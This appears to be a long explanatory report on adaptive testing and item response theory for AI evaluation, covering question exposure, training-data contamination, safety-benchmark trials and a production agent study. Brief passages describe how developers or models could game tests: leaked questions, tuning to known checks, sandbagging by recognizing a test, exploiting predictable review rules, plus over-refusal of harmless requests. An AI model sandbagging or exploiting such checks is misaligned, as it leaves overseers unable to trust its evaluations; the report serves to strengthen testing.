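The fourth method uses shadow tests. Before each question, the program assembles a complete exam that satisfies all the content rules, includes the questions already answered and is as informative as possible at the current estimate. It asks the best unused question from that exam and then assembles a new one. Van der Linden and Veldkamp added a lottery before the examinee starts, which makes some overused questions ineligible for that person. After each examinee, the program updates the odds:

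new chance of being eligible = old chance × (ceiling / exposure rate so far)

With a 25% ceiling, a question that has always been eligible and has gone to 70% of examinees would become eligible for 36% of them. If its exposure later fell to 20%, its chance of eligibility would rise to 45%. The program caps this chance at 100%, and it skips the random draw for eligibility if the remaining questions can't satisfy the content rules for an examinee.

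This method needs no simulations in advance. Van der Linden and Veldkamp tested it on 10,000 simulated examinees with a 50-question exam. Every question and passage stayed below the 25% ceiling, except for random overshoots of less than one percentage point, and the method had a negligible effect on the error in the ability estimates. Their bank had 753 questions, and the exam already had to satisfy 433 content constraints, so a few more made little difference. A small bank would have fewer good substitutes.

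### When test questions reach the training data

AI developers can expose a test in ways that no exam board had to worry about. A model may remember test prompts and answers that get into its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A developer can also adjust a model until it does well on checks the developer knows about, with or without training it on the exact prompts.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure directly. He built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values. The right value depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. He then trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after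 he reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after he also changed the names and structure of the data. Models without the facts scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so the gains show the effect of memory alone. They can't be subtracted from an ordinary benchmark score to correct it for exposure.

Contamination can leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases. Models deliberately trained on the test questions gained 0.187 in accuracy, or almost 19 percentage points. But among 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed much only when some models had an advantage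 of about 0.16 over others. The differences among the public models were mostly far smaller.

This result is less reassuring for oversight than for leaderboards. The 47 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody was trying to win a particular contract with them. Xiao and Cheng also added a heavily contaminated model to the ranking for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and it fell 17 places when they switched to paraphrased questions. Their paraphrase check did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but newly written questions did.

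A pass mark is also more vulnerable to leaks than a ranking, because it depends on the score itself. Under the six-more rule for invoices, a system half a logit below the standard passes 38% of the tasks and has a 5% chance of being cleared. If leaked tasks raised its pass rate by the same 0.187, to about 56%, its chance of being cleared would be 83%.

### Exposure in an adaptive test for language models

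In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) present ATLAS, an adaptive test for language models that chooses at random among the five most informative questions. They calibrated it on thousands of models' answers to public benchmarks, so it avoids the shortage of examinees that affects most AI tests. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, 41 chosen questions from a bank of 5,600 estimated θ with a mean error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. ATLAS did less well on GSM8K, where 70 chosen questions and 100 random ones both had a mean error of 0.150, and the random questions gave better estimates of overall accuracy.

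Li and colleagues report average exposure below 12% on all five of their main benchmarks and conclude that ATLAS doesn't rely excessively on a small subset of questions. But average exposure depends only on the length of the test and the size of the bank, so it can't show whether some questions are overused. For HellaSwag, 41 questions from a bank of 5,600 should give an average of 0.7%, but the reported figure is 3.9%. The two figures would agree if the reported average left out questions that no model received, which would mean ATLAS used only about a fifth of the bank.

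The ATLAS paper doesn't report the highest exposure rate, the figure that exam boards usually cap. But under its published procedure, ATLAS starts every model at θ = 0 and asks the question with the difficulty closest to zero, so every model gets the same first question and that question has an exposure rate of 100%. On average, two models shared at least 11% of their HellaSwag questions, compared with about 0.7% if the bank were used evenly. The shared first question explains only about 2.5 percentage points of that overlap.

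Small question banks make the problem worse. Li and colleagues also tried ATLAS on separate subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. For college chemistry, computer security and high-school computer science, with banks of 77 to 94 questions, the strictest precision setting gave every question to every model, so adapting the test changed only the order of the questions.

This would matter for a private safety test that used the same procedure as ATLAS, but it matters little for ATLAS itself, because the benchmarks are public and Li and colleagues have published the calibrated banks.

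### Testing one model again and again

Exam boards set exposure ceilings for many people who each take the exam a few times at most, but an AI developer may submit ten versions of the same model. If the tester uses the developer's servers, the developer can also keep an exact copy of every prompt, so a question may be compromised after one use.

A ceiling for the whole population does little here. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* points out that a question can stay below its overall ceiling and still go to a much larger share of examinees at one ability level. Successive versions of a model are likely to have similar values of θ, so the program will keep selecting many of the same questions. If the program selects a question in each of ten tests, and the Sympson-Hetter lottery lets it through a quarter of the time, the developer has a 94% chance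 of seeing it at least once. Random choice among the best five has the same weakness. Layers use more of the bank, but they only slow the rate at which the developer sees it. Even if every test drew 50 questions evenly from a bank of 500, the developer would have seen about 65% of the bank after ten tests.

The shadow-test method transfers better to AI testing if the tester replaces its lottery with a record of which questions each developer has seen. Once a question has gone to one of a developer's models, it can't be used for any of that developer's later models. The NCLEX has a similar rule for candidates who retake it. However, a bank of 500 questions then lasts for only ten tests of 50, and the later tests have to use whatever is left, which may be poorly matched to the model. Van der Linden and Veldkamp also suggest replacing questions after a set number of uses and setting lower ceilings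 where leaks are more likely, both of which would work for AI tests.

Rotating question pools, as ETS did, helps only if developers don't see the old pools again. A tester therefore needs a steady supply of new questions, and Singh's results suggest that rewording old ones isn't enough. New questions also need calibration, which can leak them before the first real test. Testers can avoid this by calibrating on downloadable open-weight models that they run on their own computers. But different questions may be hard for the model under test.

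Even a developer that never trains on the questions can get a misleading score. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good and each gets an estimate with a standard error of 0.3. If the developer releases the version with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.46 too high on average. A final test on questions that weren't used to choose the version would remove this bias. It wouldn't stop sandbagging, since a model may be able to recognize a test without having seen its questions.

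Reviewers who check an AI system's everyday work have one advantage, because the system keeps producing new cases. But they are vulnerable if their rule for choosing cases is predictable. If they only check refunds above $500, a developer can make the system careful with those and leave its other mistakes unfixed. Giving every output some chance of review would help, but keeping the individual cases secret wouldn't.

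## Adaptive safety tests on 192 language models

The largest trial of adaptive testing for AI safety so far came out in August 2026. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen items could stand in for some benchmarks of several hundred. Moderately larger random samples worked as well, though. Automatic judges marked all the answers, so the savings in the study are in model runs and automatic scoring. The researchers did not measure how much human attention the method would save.

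### Capability tests came first

Researchers first applied adaptive testing to language models to reduce computing costs. Running one model through the full HELM suite, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 GPU hours or about $10,000 in fees, according to Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023). *Position*, their paper, argues for testing AI the way exam boards test people.

The safety studies build on a method that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues presented in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models' answers on six capability benchmarks. They then used it to follow six other models through training, always asking the item with the most Fisher information. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, this tracked progress with less noise than random items did and better predicted how the models ranked on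 a related benchmark, while using a fiftieth as many items. Replacing raw accuracy with an estimate of θ improved the predictions, while adaptive selection reduced the noise.

Stanford has built a simpler version into HELM. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch model in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* because the two-parameter model predicted answers no better on their data. To reach the same reliability as random selection, their adaptive test needed 53% fewer questions on average and up to 86% fewer. The test takers in that comparison were simulated, as in Lord's early work. They also tested one real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and adaptive selection gave clearly smaller errors than random selection over the first 200 questions.

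They also trained a program to predict a question's difficulty from its wording, and it did about as well as ordinary calibration. This could help testers who constantly need new questions, since they could estimate each one's difficulty without testing it on any model.

### Eight benchmarks and three traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked each model each question once, with the randomness in its answers turned down to zero. After they removed items on which every model got the same mark, 5,067 were left:

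| Benchmark | What it tests | Automatic judge | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Specially trained language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
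| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity score | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Search for set phrases | 200 | Contextual harm |

The last column comes from a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The team fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, giving each language model eight values of θ. They then analysed the correlations between those values for the 134 models with a valid mark on every item. One trait explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

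They settled on three factors, but the evidence for the third is weaker. Some of their statistical checks favoured two, and they treat only "at least two" as secure. They also describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, rather than as proven traits. This caution seems right, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusals yet groups with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two benchmarks whose judges search for set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how models word their answers.

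### Why one average safety score misleads

The best-supported finding is that models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones as well. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

Suppose a model scores 70% on all three benchmarks, and its developer then makes it stricter, so that it scores 90% on HarmBench, 90% on SORRY-Bench and 40% on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average rises from 70% to 73%, although it now refuses 60% of the harmless requests, up from 30%. This happens because two of the benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests and only one measures over-refusal. With one benchmark of each kind, the average would have fallen from 70% to 65%. The "safety score" therefore depends on how many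 benchmarks of each kind are included.

An average of conflicting benchmarks is also hard to estimate from a small sample, because the differences between models partly cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on every refusal benchmark meant a stricter model. These are the rank correlations between 25 items and the full set of eight benchmarks:

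| Score to be estimated | 25 random items | 25 adaptive items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the eight | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Reversing one benchmark's scores helped more than adaptive selection did and required no extra resources. The reversed average is still not a good target for developers, because it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests. It measures a model's position on one scale, and someone still has to decide which position is best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the traits separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

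### What ten chosen items can replace

To test the savings, the team split the models at random 20 times. Each time, they calibrated the items on 75% of the models and used the short tests to predict the other 25%'s scores on the full benchmark. They compared each short test with 100 random sets of items of the same size and used the same method to turn both into predictions, so the comparison is fair.

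On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively selected items gave 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. They also put the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, adaptive selection reduced error by only 4 to 21%. With 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

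Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the ten-item tests as a 97 to 99% reduction in cost compared with the full benchmarks, but most of that reduction comes from accepting a less precise answer. If the error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, a random sample would need about 15 items to match an 18% advantage and about 23 to match a 34% advantage. Replacing the 296 HarmBench items with 23 random ones would cut the number of items by 92%. Careful selection reduces the 15 to 23 random items to ten, which saves another 5 to 13.

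Adaptive testing did better when the target was the average of all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. At 25 items, its error was 22% lower than random selection's, and random selection needed roughly 55 items to reach the same error. Past 100 items, the two methods did not clearly differ.

Random samples probably catch up for two reasons. First, a benchmark has a limited number of highly informative items, and an adaptive test uses them early. Second, the target is the average over the whole benchmark, including the items that an adaptive test avoids. A random sample gets closer to that average as it grows, even if the statistical model is wrong. An adaptive test infers the results on unasked items from the statistical model's curves, so errors in the curves remain even when the test gets longer.

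The team also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three traits, which every model takes in full. Compared with random sets of 25 items, the fixed tests reduced error by 24% for refusal strictness and 15% for truthfulness, but only 3% for contextual harm.

All these results describe how well a short test reproduces a long one. If HarmBench poorly predicts how a model treats real users, ten of its items will predict it just as poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that future models will need a new calibration, which matters because developers release new models every few months.

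### A second trial, with six benchmarks

Two months earlier, Spagliardi and colleagues had published a similar trial, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They took the procedure from Fluid Benchmarking and gave every model the same number of items. In each run they held back ten models, calibrated on the rest and checked whether the short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. They counted a rank correlation of 0.90 as success:

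| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation of a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection clearly beat random selection on three benchmarks and narrowly beat it on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. On AIR-Bench, a broad set of prompts covering 314 categories of risk, six adaptively chosen items were enough, 99.9% fewer than the full set. But 38 random items reached a correlation of 0.93 and would have cut the set by 99.3%. Grading the 32 extra answers would be trivial for a computer but could take a person a couple of hours.

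On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, adaptive selection did much worse than random selection. Random samples reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is the calibration, because they held back ten of the 29 models and had to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of over 11,000 items from the other 19. But the method worked on WMDP with equally few models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

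On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptive items predicted scores better than ten random ones, while Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection gave no advantage in ranking ten models. The two teams used different models and different versions of the benchmark, and predicting a score is a different task from ranking models. Still, the conflicting results suggest that a tester can't know in advance whether adaptive selection will help on a given benchmark.

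Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to help most where items differ widely in discrimination. This rule worked for AIR-Bench but failed for SimpleSafetyTests, where adaptive selection had a clear advantage even though the items were the most alike. It also didn't predict the long-run failure on SafetyBench.

They also argue that θ separates models whose ordinary scores are all nearly perfect. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models score above 95%, but their θ values range from 1.19 to 6.06. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because counting failures also separates such models. On 1,000 items, a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe answers, while a score of 99.9% means 1.

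The paper's alternative to adaptive testing is a fixed subset of items that every model takes. The program builds it one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. This cut the number of items by 99.8% on AIR-Bench and by 80 to 92% on the other benchmarks where the adaptive test had an advantage. A fixed subset is easier to run and makes models simple to compare, but every developer whose model is tested sees every item in it. It is therefore a poor choice for a private test that the same developers' models take repeatedly.

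Either kind of short test saves effort overall only if it is used enough times to make up for the work of calibrating it. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) describe their own adaptive test, which handles graded scores as well as passes and fails and stops testing two models once the evidence is strong enough to say which is better. They estimate that the savings match the calibration effort after roughly 70 model evaluations on a benchmark. A laboratory that checks every training checkpoint could reach that number quickly, but an outside auditor who sees a few models a year might never reach it.

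### A calibrated bank of attacks

Stanford AIMS Lab proposes the same approach for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Testers now often try whatever comes to mind and write up what worked, which makes results hard to compare between models. The proposal starts with a written plan that specifies the kinds of attack to cover, how many of each, how hard they should be and what counts as a failure. Experts and language models then write the attacks, which the testers calibrate on a panel of reference models.

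Each new model then takes an adaptive test drawn from this bank. The textbook suggests stopping after 30 to 50 attacks and estimates that an adaptive test needs only a third to a half as many attacks as a fixed test for the same precision. That estimate is based on ordinary adaptive tests, and the textbook gives no trial with real models. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results, random sampling caught up on most single benchmarks at about the same length, 30 to 50 items.

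The bank has to include harmless requests too, or a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The testers also have to decide how many tries an attacker gets. An attack that works 1% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. A bank calibrated on single attempts is therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

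A calibrated bank is useful for comparing models and checking whether a new version is weaker than the last. It can't reveal kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. People still need time to experiment to find those, and choosing items well doesn't reduce that work.

### If people did the grading

Running a model costs far less than asking a person. Spagliardi and colleagues collected roughly 370,000 short answers to SafetyBench and WMDP from 29 models for about $100, or less than a thirtieth of a cent each. The graders in *HREF* (2024), a study of how well models follow instructions, earned $16 an hour. At that wage, a five-minute grade costs $1.33, about as much as 5,000 of those answers. So a reduction in test length that hardly matters to a computing budget could matter a lot to a team of reviewers.

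Suppose a person needs five minutes to grade each answer on a benchmark of 300 items. Grading the full benchmark takes 25 hours per model, and grading ten well-chosen items takes 50 minutes. By the estimate above, a random sample with the same precision would need 15 to 23 items, or 75 to 115 minutes. Of the roughly 24 hours saved per model, choosing items well rather than at random therefore accounts for about 25 to 65 minutes. Five minutes per answer may be too long an estimate. The *HREF* graders took about three minutes to compare two answers, and at that speed all these times would be 40% shorter.

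The method would be impractical if people also had to grade the answers used for calibration, because grading 300 answers from each of 192 models would take 4,800 hours. Saving that much time would require testing about 200 more models if the alternative were grading the full benchmark, and more than 4,400 if it were random sampling. In practice, an automatic judge would have to grade the calibration answers, and people would grade only the final ten answers.

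That arrangement is risky because it chooses the items that best separate models by the automatic judge's scores, and human grades may separate the models differently. No published study seems to have tried adaptive testing on human-graded safety answers, but Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested a similar method on translations and summaries. They fitted an item response model to automatic scores, chose the items with the highest product of difficulty and discrimination, and checked how well human ratings of those items reproduced the model ranking from human ratings of the full set.

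For translation, this method needed 87% as many human-rated items as random selection did. For summaries, it needed 99.5% as many items when people did the final rating, but only 79% when a language model did. This isn't a strong test of item response theory, because the summaries came from only 17 models and 100 texts, and the method always favoured hard items instead of matching them to the models. But it clearly shows that we can't assume savings measured with an automatic judge will carry over to people.

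Zouhar and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, which chose items on which the automatic scores ranked the models in the same order as on the whole set. It needed about 71% as many human-rated items as random selection for both translations and summaries. With weak automatic scores that only compare strings of text, the informed methods did no better than random selection. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) mentions earlier work with human judgments, in which Sedoc and Ungar reduced the number of samples they needed by applying item response theory to comparisons between pairs of system responses.

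Counting items can also overstate the time saved. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation data, items that were harder for the models tended to take people longer to rate (correlation 0.33). An adaptive test gives strong models hard items, so grading their answers to ten selected items may take longer than grading their answers to ten random ones.

A team that wanted to use a ten-item safety test with human graders would need to check, among other things, whether the automatic judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 5% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 2% of one model's safe answers and 10% of the other's, it will report failure rates of 6.4% and 14%. Choosing better items won't fix that, so people would have to check the judge on a sample of each model's answers.

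Mistakes by the human graders would also matter more. One wrong grade changes a simple pass rate by ten percentage points when there are ten answers, compared with a third of a point when there are 300. A second person could grade all ten answers in another 50 minutes, which is probably worth the time. A fixed set of 25 answers might be quicker to finish than ten chosen adaptively, because several people could grade the fixed set at the same time.

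The most important check is whether ten human grades predict how people would grade a model's answers to the full benchmark. This check requires people to grade the full benchmark for at least a few models. At five minutes an answer, grading ten models would take 250 hours. A team that tests only a few models a year would do better to spend that time grading random samples.

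## A production AI agent on which simple sampling did better

Most trials of adaptive testing for AI give many different models one test each, but a company that maintains an AI agent tests nearly the same system repeatedly. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied one such agent while working at Meta. It answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month. Several sophisticated ways of choosing its test questions did worse than random sampling, and She and Lin put a simple method into use. But the most sophisticated method they tried was the most accurate.

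### Choosing among 519 questions

The agent's benchmark has 519 questions written by the company's analysts. A full run takes about three hours, and a program marks each answer as a pass or a fail. She and Lin had records of 574 runs over 52 days. They calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days, then used short tests to estimate the overall pass rate in each of the 287 later runs. Splitting the runs by date is realistic because testers have to judge new versions by what they learned from old ones.

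The baseline was the plain pass rate on a random sample. Three other methods picked a fixed set of questions for every run. The simplest sorted the questions by Rasch difficulty, divided the list into as many groups as there were questions to ask, and took the middle question from each group. The other two clustered similar questions, judging similarity either by past results or by estimated difficulty and discrimination, and took the most typical question from each cluster.

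She and Lin also ran two adaptive tests. One used the Rasch model, which assumes a single trait. The other used a two-parameter model with several traits and always asked the question that most reduced the combined uncertainty about all of them. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Questions asked | Random sample | Difficulty groups | Clusters by past results | Clusters by item estimates | Adaptive, one trait | Adaptive, several traits |
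|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.11 | 6.53 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 2.77 | 5.47 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The one-trait adaptive test did worse than random sampling at every length from 10 to 75 questions, and both clustering methods did worse than random sampling at 200 questions or more. At every length, difficulty groups beat random sampling, and the adaptive test with several traits beat both.

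She and Lin also tried skipping questions whose results had rarely changed and reusing the old results. This was less accurate than random sampling for the same amount of work, probably because an old result can't reflect a change in the agent.

About 330 random questions would match the accuracy of 200 chosen by the adaptive test with several traits, and about 260 would match 200 drawn from difficulty groups. If people spent five minutes grading each answer, the adaptive test would save roughly 11 hours per run compared with random sampling, and the difficulty groups would save roughly 5.

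However, some of the adaptive tests' advantage may come from scoring. She and Lin scored random samples by their plain pass rate, but for the adaptive tests they used the statistical model to fill in the unasked questions. Better scoring alone can help a lot. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full score on 19 benchmarks. Using a regression to score random samples of 50 questions reduced the error by 37%, which was better than most methods that chose their questions carefully. She and Lin didn't try regression on their random samples. The advantage of their difficulty groups does come from question selection, because a simple weighted pass rate on the same questions did almost as well (an error of 1.43 at 200 questions).

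Random sampling's results can also vary from one draw to the next. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, describes the method as often strong but unstable. She and Lin's figures for random sampling hide this variation because they are averages over 20 draws. A tester who draws only one sample may get too many hard questions, which sampling from each difficulty group prevents.

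She and Lin chose difficulty groups for everyday use because they are easier to run. The agent can answer all the questions in parallel, and developers can compare two versions question by question. In an adaptive test, each question depends on the previous answers, so the agent has to answer them in order and two versions may get different questions. The study didn't measure how often a short test misses a version that has become worse, which may matter more to developers than the average error.

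### Why clustering failed

She and Lin offer two explanations for the poor results of clustering. First, past runs of one agent resemble each other, so they may contain too few distinct patterns to estimate several parameters per question reliably, whereas sorting by difficulty needs only one number per question. Second, 200 questions are a large share of a 519-question benchmark, which makes random sampling hard to beat. Random sampling's error is about 22% smaller than it would be for 200 questions from a very large benchmark, by the usual formula for sampling without replacement.

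Unreliable estimates can't be the whole explanation, because the most accurate adaptive test used the same kind of estimates. A more specific problem may be that clustering uses one question to represent a whole cluster, so a badly formed cluster directly distorts the score.

Covering the whole benchmark also seems to matter. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied the related problem of choosing a few whole benchmarks that predict a model's scores on the rest. Across 11 collections of scores, rules that gave every benchmark a good stand-in generally predicted new models better than rules that maximized information. A rule based on entropy, for example, favours a benchmark unlike all the others, even though its scores don't help predict theirs.

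### Discrimination estimates inflated by luck

Model misfit occurs when examinees do not answer the way the statistical model assumes. Even when the model's assumptions are right, a small or uniform calibration group gives poor estimates of the items' properties.

The danger is greatest for discrimination. If every calibration model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit. With few models, this can happen by luck. Suppose an item has nothing to do with ability and six of 12 models pass it. The chance that they are the six strongest is 1 in 924, so a bank of 30,000 such items would contain about 32 that appear to separate strong and weak models perfectly.

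Suppose a bank has 500 items, all with a true discrimination of 1, and a program picks the 25 with the highest estimated discrimination. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.5, those 25 estimates would average about 2, and the program would calculate about four times as much information as the items actually provide.

The split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect on HarmBench as well as AdvBench, averaging over ten random splits of their models. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula for Fisher information, for items at the examinee's own level:

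| Benchmark | Discrimination kept | Information kept | Actual standard error compared with the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no priors | 28% | 8% | 3.6 times as large |
| AdvBench, with priors | 68% | 46% | 1.5 times as large |
| HarmBench, no priors | 38% | 14% | 2.6 times as large |
| HarmBench, with priors | 76% | 58% | 1.3 times as large |

Priors clearly help, but the selected items still give only about half the information they appear to offer. This shortfall should be somewhat smaller when testers calibrate on all the models instead of half.

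Selecting questions by how informative they are can work badly when there are very few models to learn from. Mandujano Reyes (July 2026, *Laplace-PSN-IRT*) used 12 models' answers to 29,309 questions, picked the questions with the most Fisher information, and checked whether they ranked the models in the same order as the full set. With 200 questions, the selected set's rank agreement was 0.53, where 1 means identical order, while random sets averaged 0.88. Averaging the information over the uncertainty in each question's difficulty raised the agreement to 0.77. Neither version reliably beat random choice at any size from 50 to 1,000 questions.

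Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same statistical model as the question estimates and was therefore easy to recover from any reasonable set of questions. That explains why random questions matched the ranking so well, but not why the selected ones matched it so much worse. A likelier cause is that the selection method rated questions at a single ability level. At the strongest model's level, 88% of the questions had almost no estimated information, so questions that suit one model can be useless for another. The ranking was also uncertain, since the analysis could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models.

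In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) report that an existing method based on Fisher information tended to do poorly in their experiments, which they attribute to its need for many calibration models. They got better results by choosing questions that each track the overall score but overlap little with one another, then using regression to predict the full score. Their method also struggled with very few calibration models.

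### Several traits and related questions

A one-trait model gives inaccurate estimates for an examinee that is good at one kind of question and bad at another. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions require looking up figures and the other half require analysis. An agent passes 90% of the lookups and 30% of the analysis questions, or 60% overall. If the program rates analysis questions as more informative and selects 40 of them and ten lookups, the agent will pass about 42% of the 50. A one-trait model will treat that result as low general ability and underestimate how well the agent would do on the unasked lookups.

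This may be why She and Lin's one-trait test did so badly when it was short. A model with several traits reduced the error at 100 questions from 2.92 to 1.97 points, but it also let discrimination vary between questions, so the extra traits may not account for all of the improvement.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found more direct evidence on safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted their data poorly, with an RMSEA (a standard measure of model misfit) of 0.32. Values above about 0.1 usually count as poor. Model rankings from their short truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with rankings from the full TruthfulQA benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.60 when they spread the same number of items over a single test for all eight benchmarks.

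Related questions cause a different error, because the program counts overlapping evidence twice. If n equally informative questions have an average correlation ρ that the trait doesn't explain, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth about 3.6. The estimate of θ may still be right on average, but its standard error will be too small, and the test will stop too early.

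Li and colleagues checked the ATLAS benchmarks for leftover correlation between questions and found little overall. On HellaSwag it averaged 0.004, which would reduce the information from a 41-question test by about 14%. Only 1% of pairs had an adjusted correlation above 0.20. But if that rate held across the bank of 5,600 questions, the average question would be correlated that strongly with about 56 others. An adaptive test might select several of them together, because similar questions tend to have similar difficulty and discrimination. A low average across all pairs is therefore less reassuring than a low average among the questions a test actually selects.

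### When the questions themselves change

An item can be harder for one group of examinees than for another equally able group, which exam designers call differential item functioning. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for it in translated benchmarks, using about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They calibrated each language separately and compared the results.

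On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in 11 languages, the ranking of questions by difficulty was fairly similar across languages, with an agreement of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. For discrimination, the agreement was only 0.19, compared with about 0.09 by chance. But after allowing for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the MGSM questions tested were still significantly easier or harder than in English, as were 32% of the questions in a translated version of MMLU.

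These shifts can make selection less reliable. Dhar and colleagues used estimates from one language to choose half of the MMLU questions for another. For new models, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.88 when they selected by difficulty alone and 0.78 when they selected by both difficulty and discrimination. A simple rule based on the questions' average accuracy also reached 0.88, so item response theory had no advantage there. On MGSM, all the methods did about equally well.

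Difficulty also seems to carry over between agents better than one might expect. She and Lin applied the difficulty groups from their original agent, without recalibration, to 299 runs of agents from five other families. Sampling by these groups beat random sampling at 11 of 12 test lengths, although not consistently in every family. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

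A tester who expects the examinees to change should therefore be wary of discrimination estimates. Selecting by difficulty is somewhat less efficient when the estimates are right, but it loses less when they are wrong.

### Models stronger than any in the calibration

Prediction tends to fail when a new model is better than all the old ones, as new models often are. When every calibration model fails an item, their answers can't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far too hard. A stronger model is much more likely to pass the item if it is only slightly too hard for them.

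Zhang and colleagues tested this by calibrating on the weakest 50% of models and predicting the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
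| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Random sample with correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression was very accurate for similar models but far off for stronger ones, and asking four times as many questions barely helped. The item response model was less far off, but still worse than a plain average. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a fully adaptive test, so its error here is unknown. It should have the same weakness, because it relies on the same kind of estimates.

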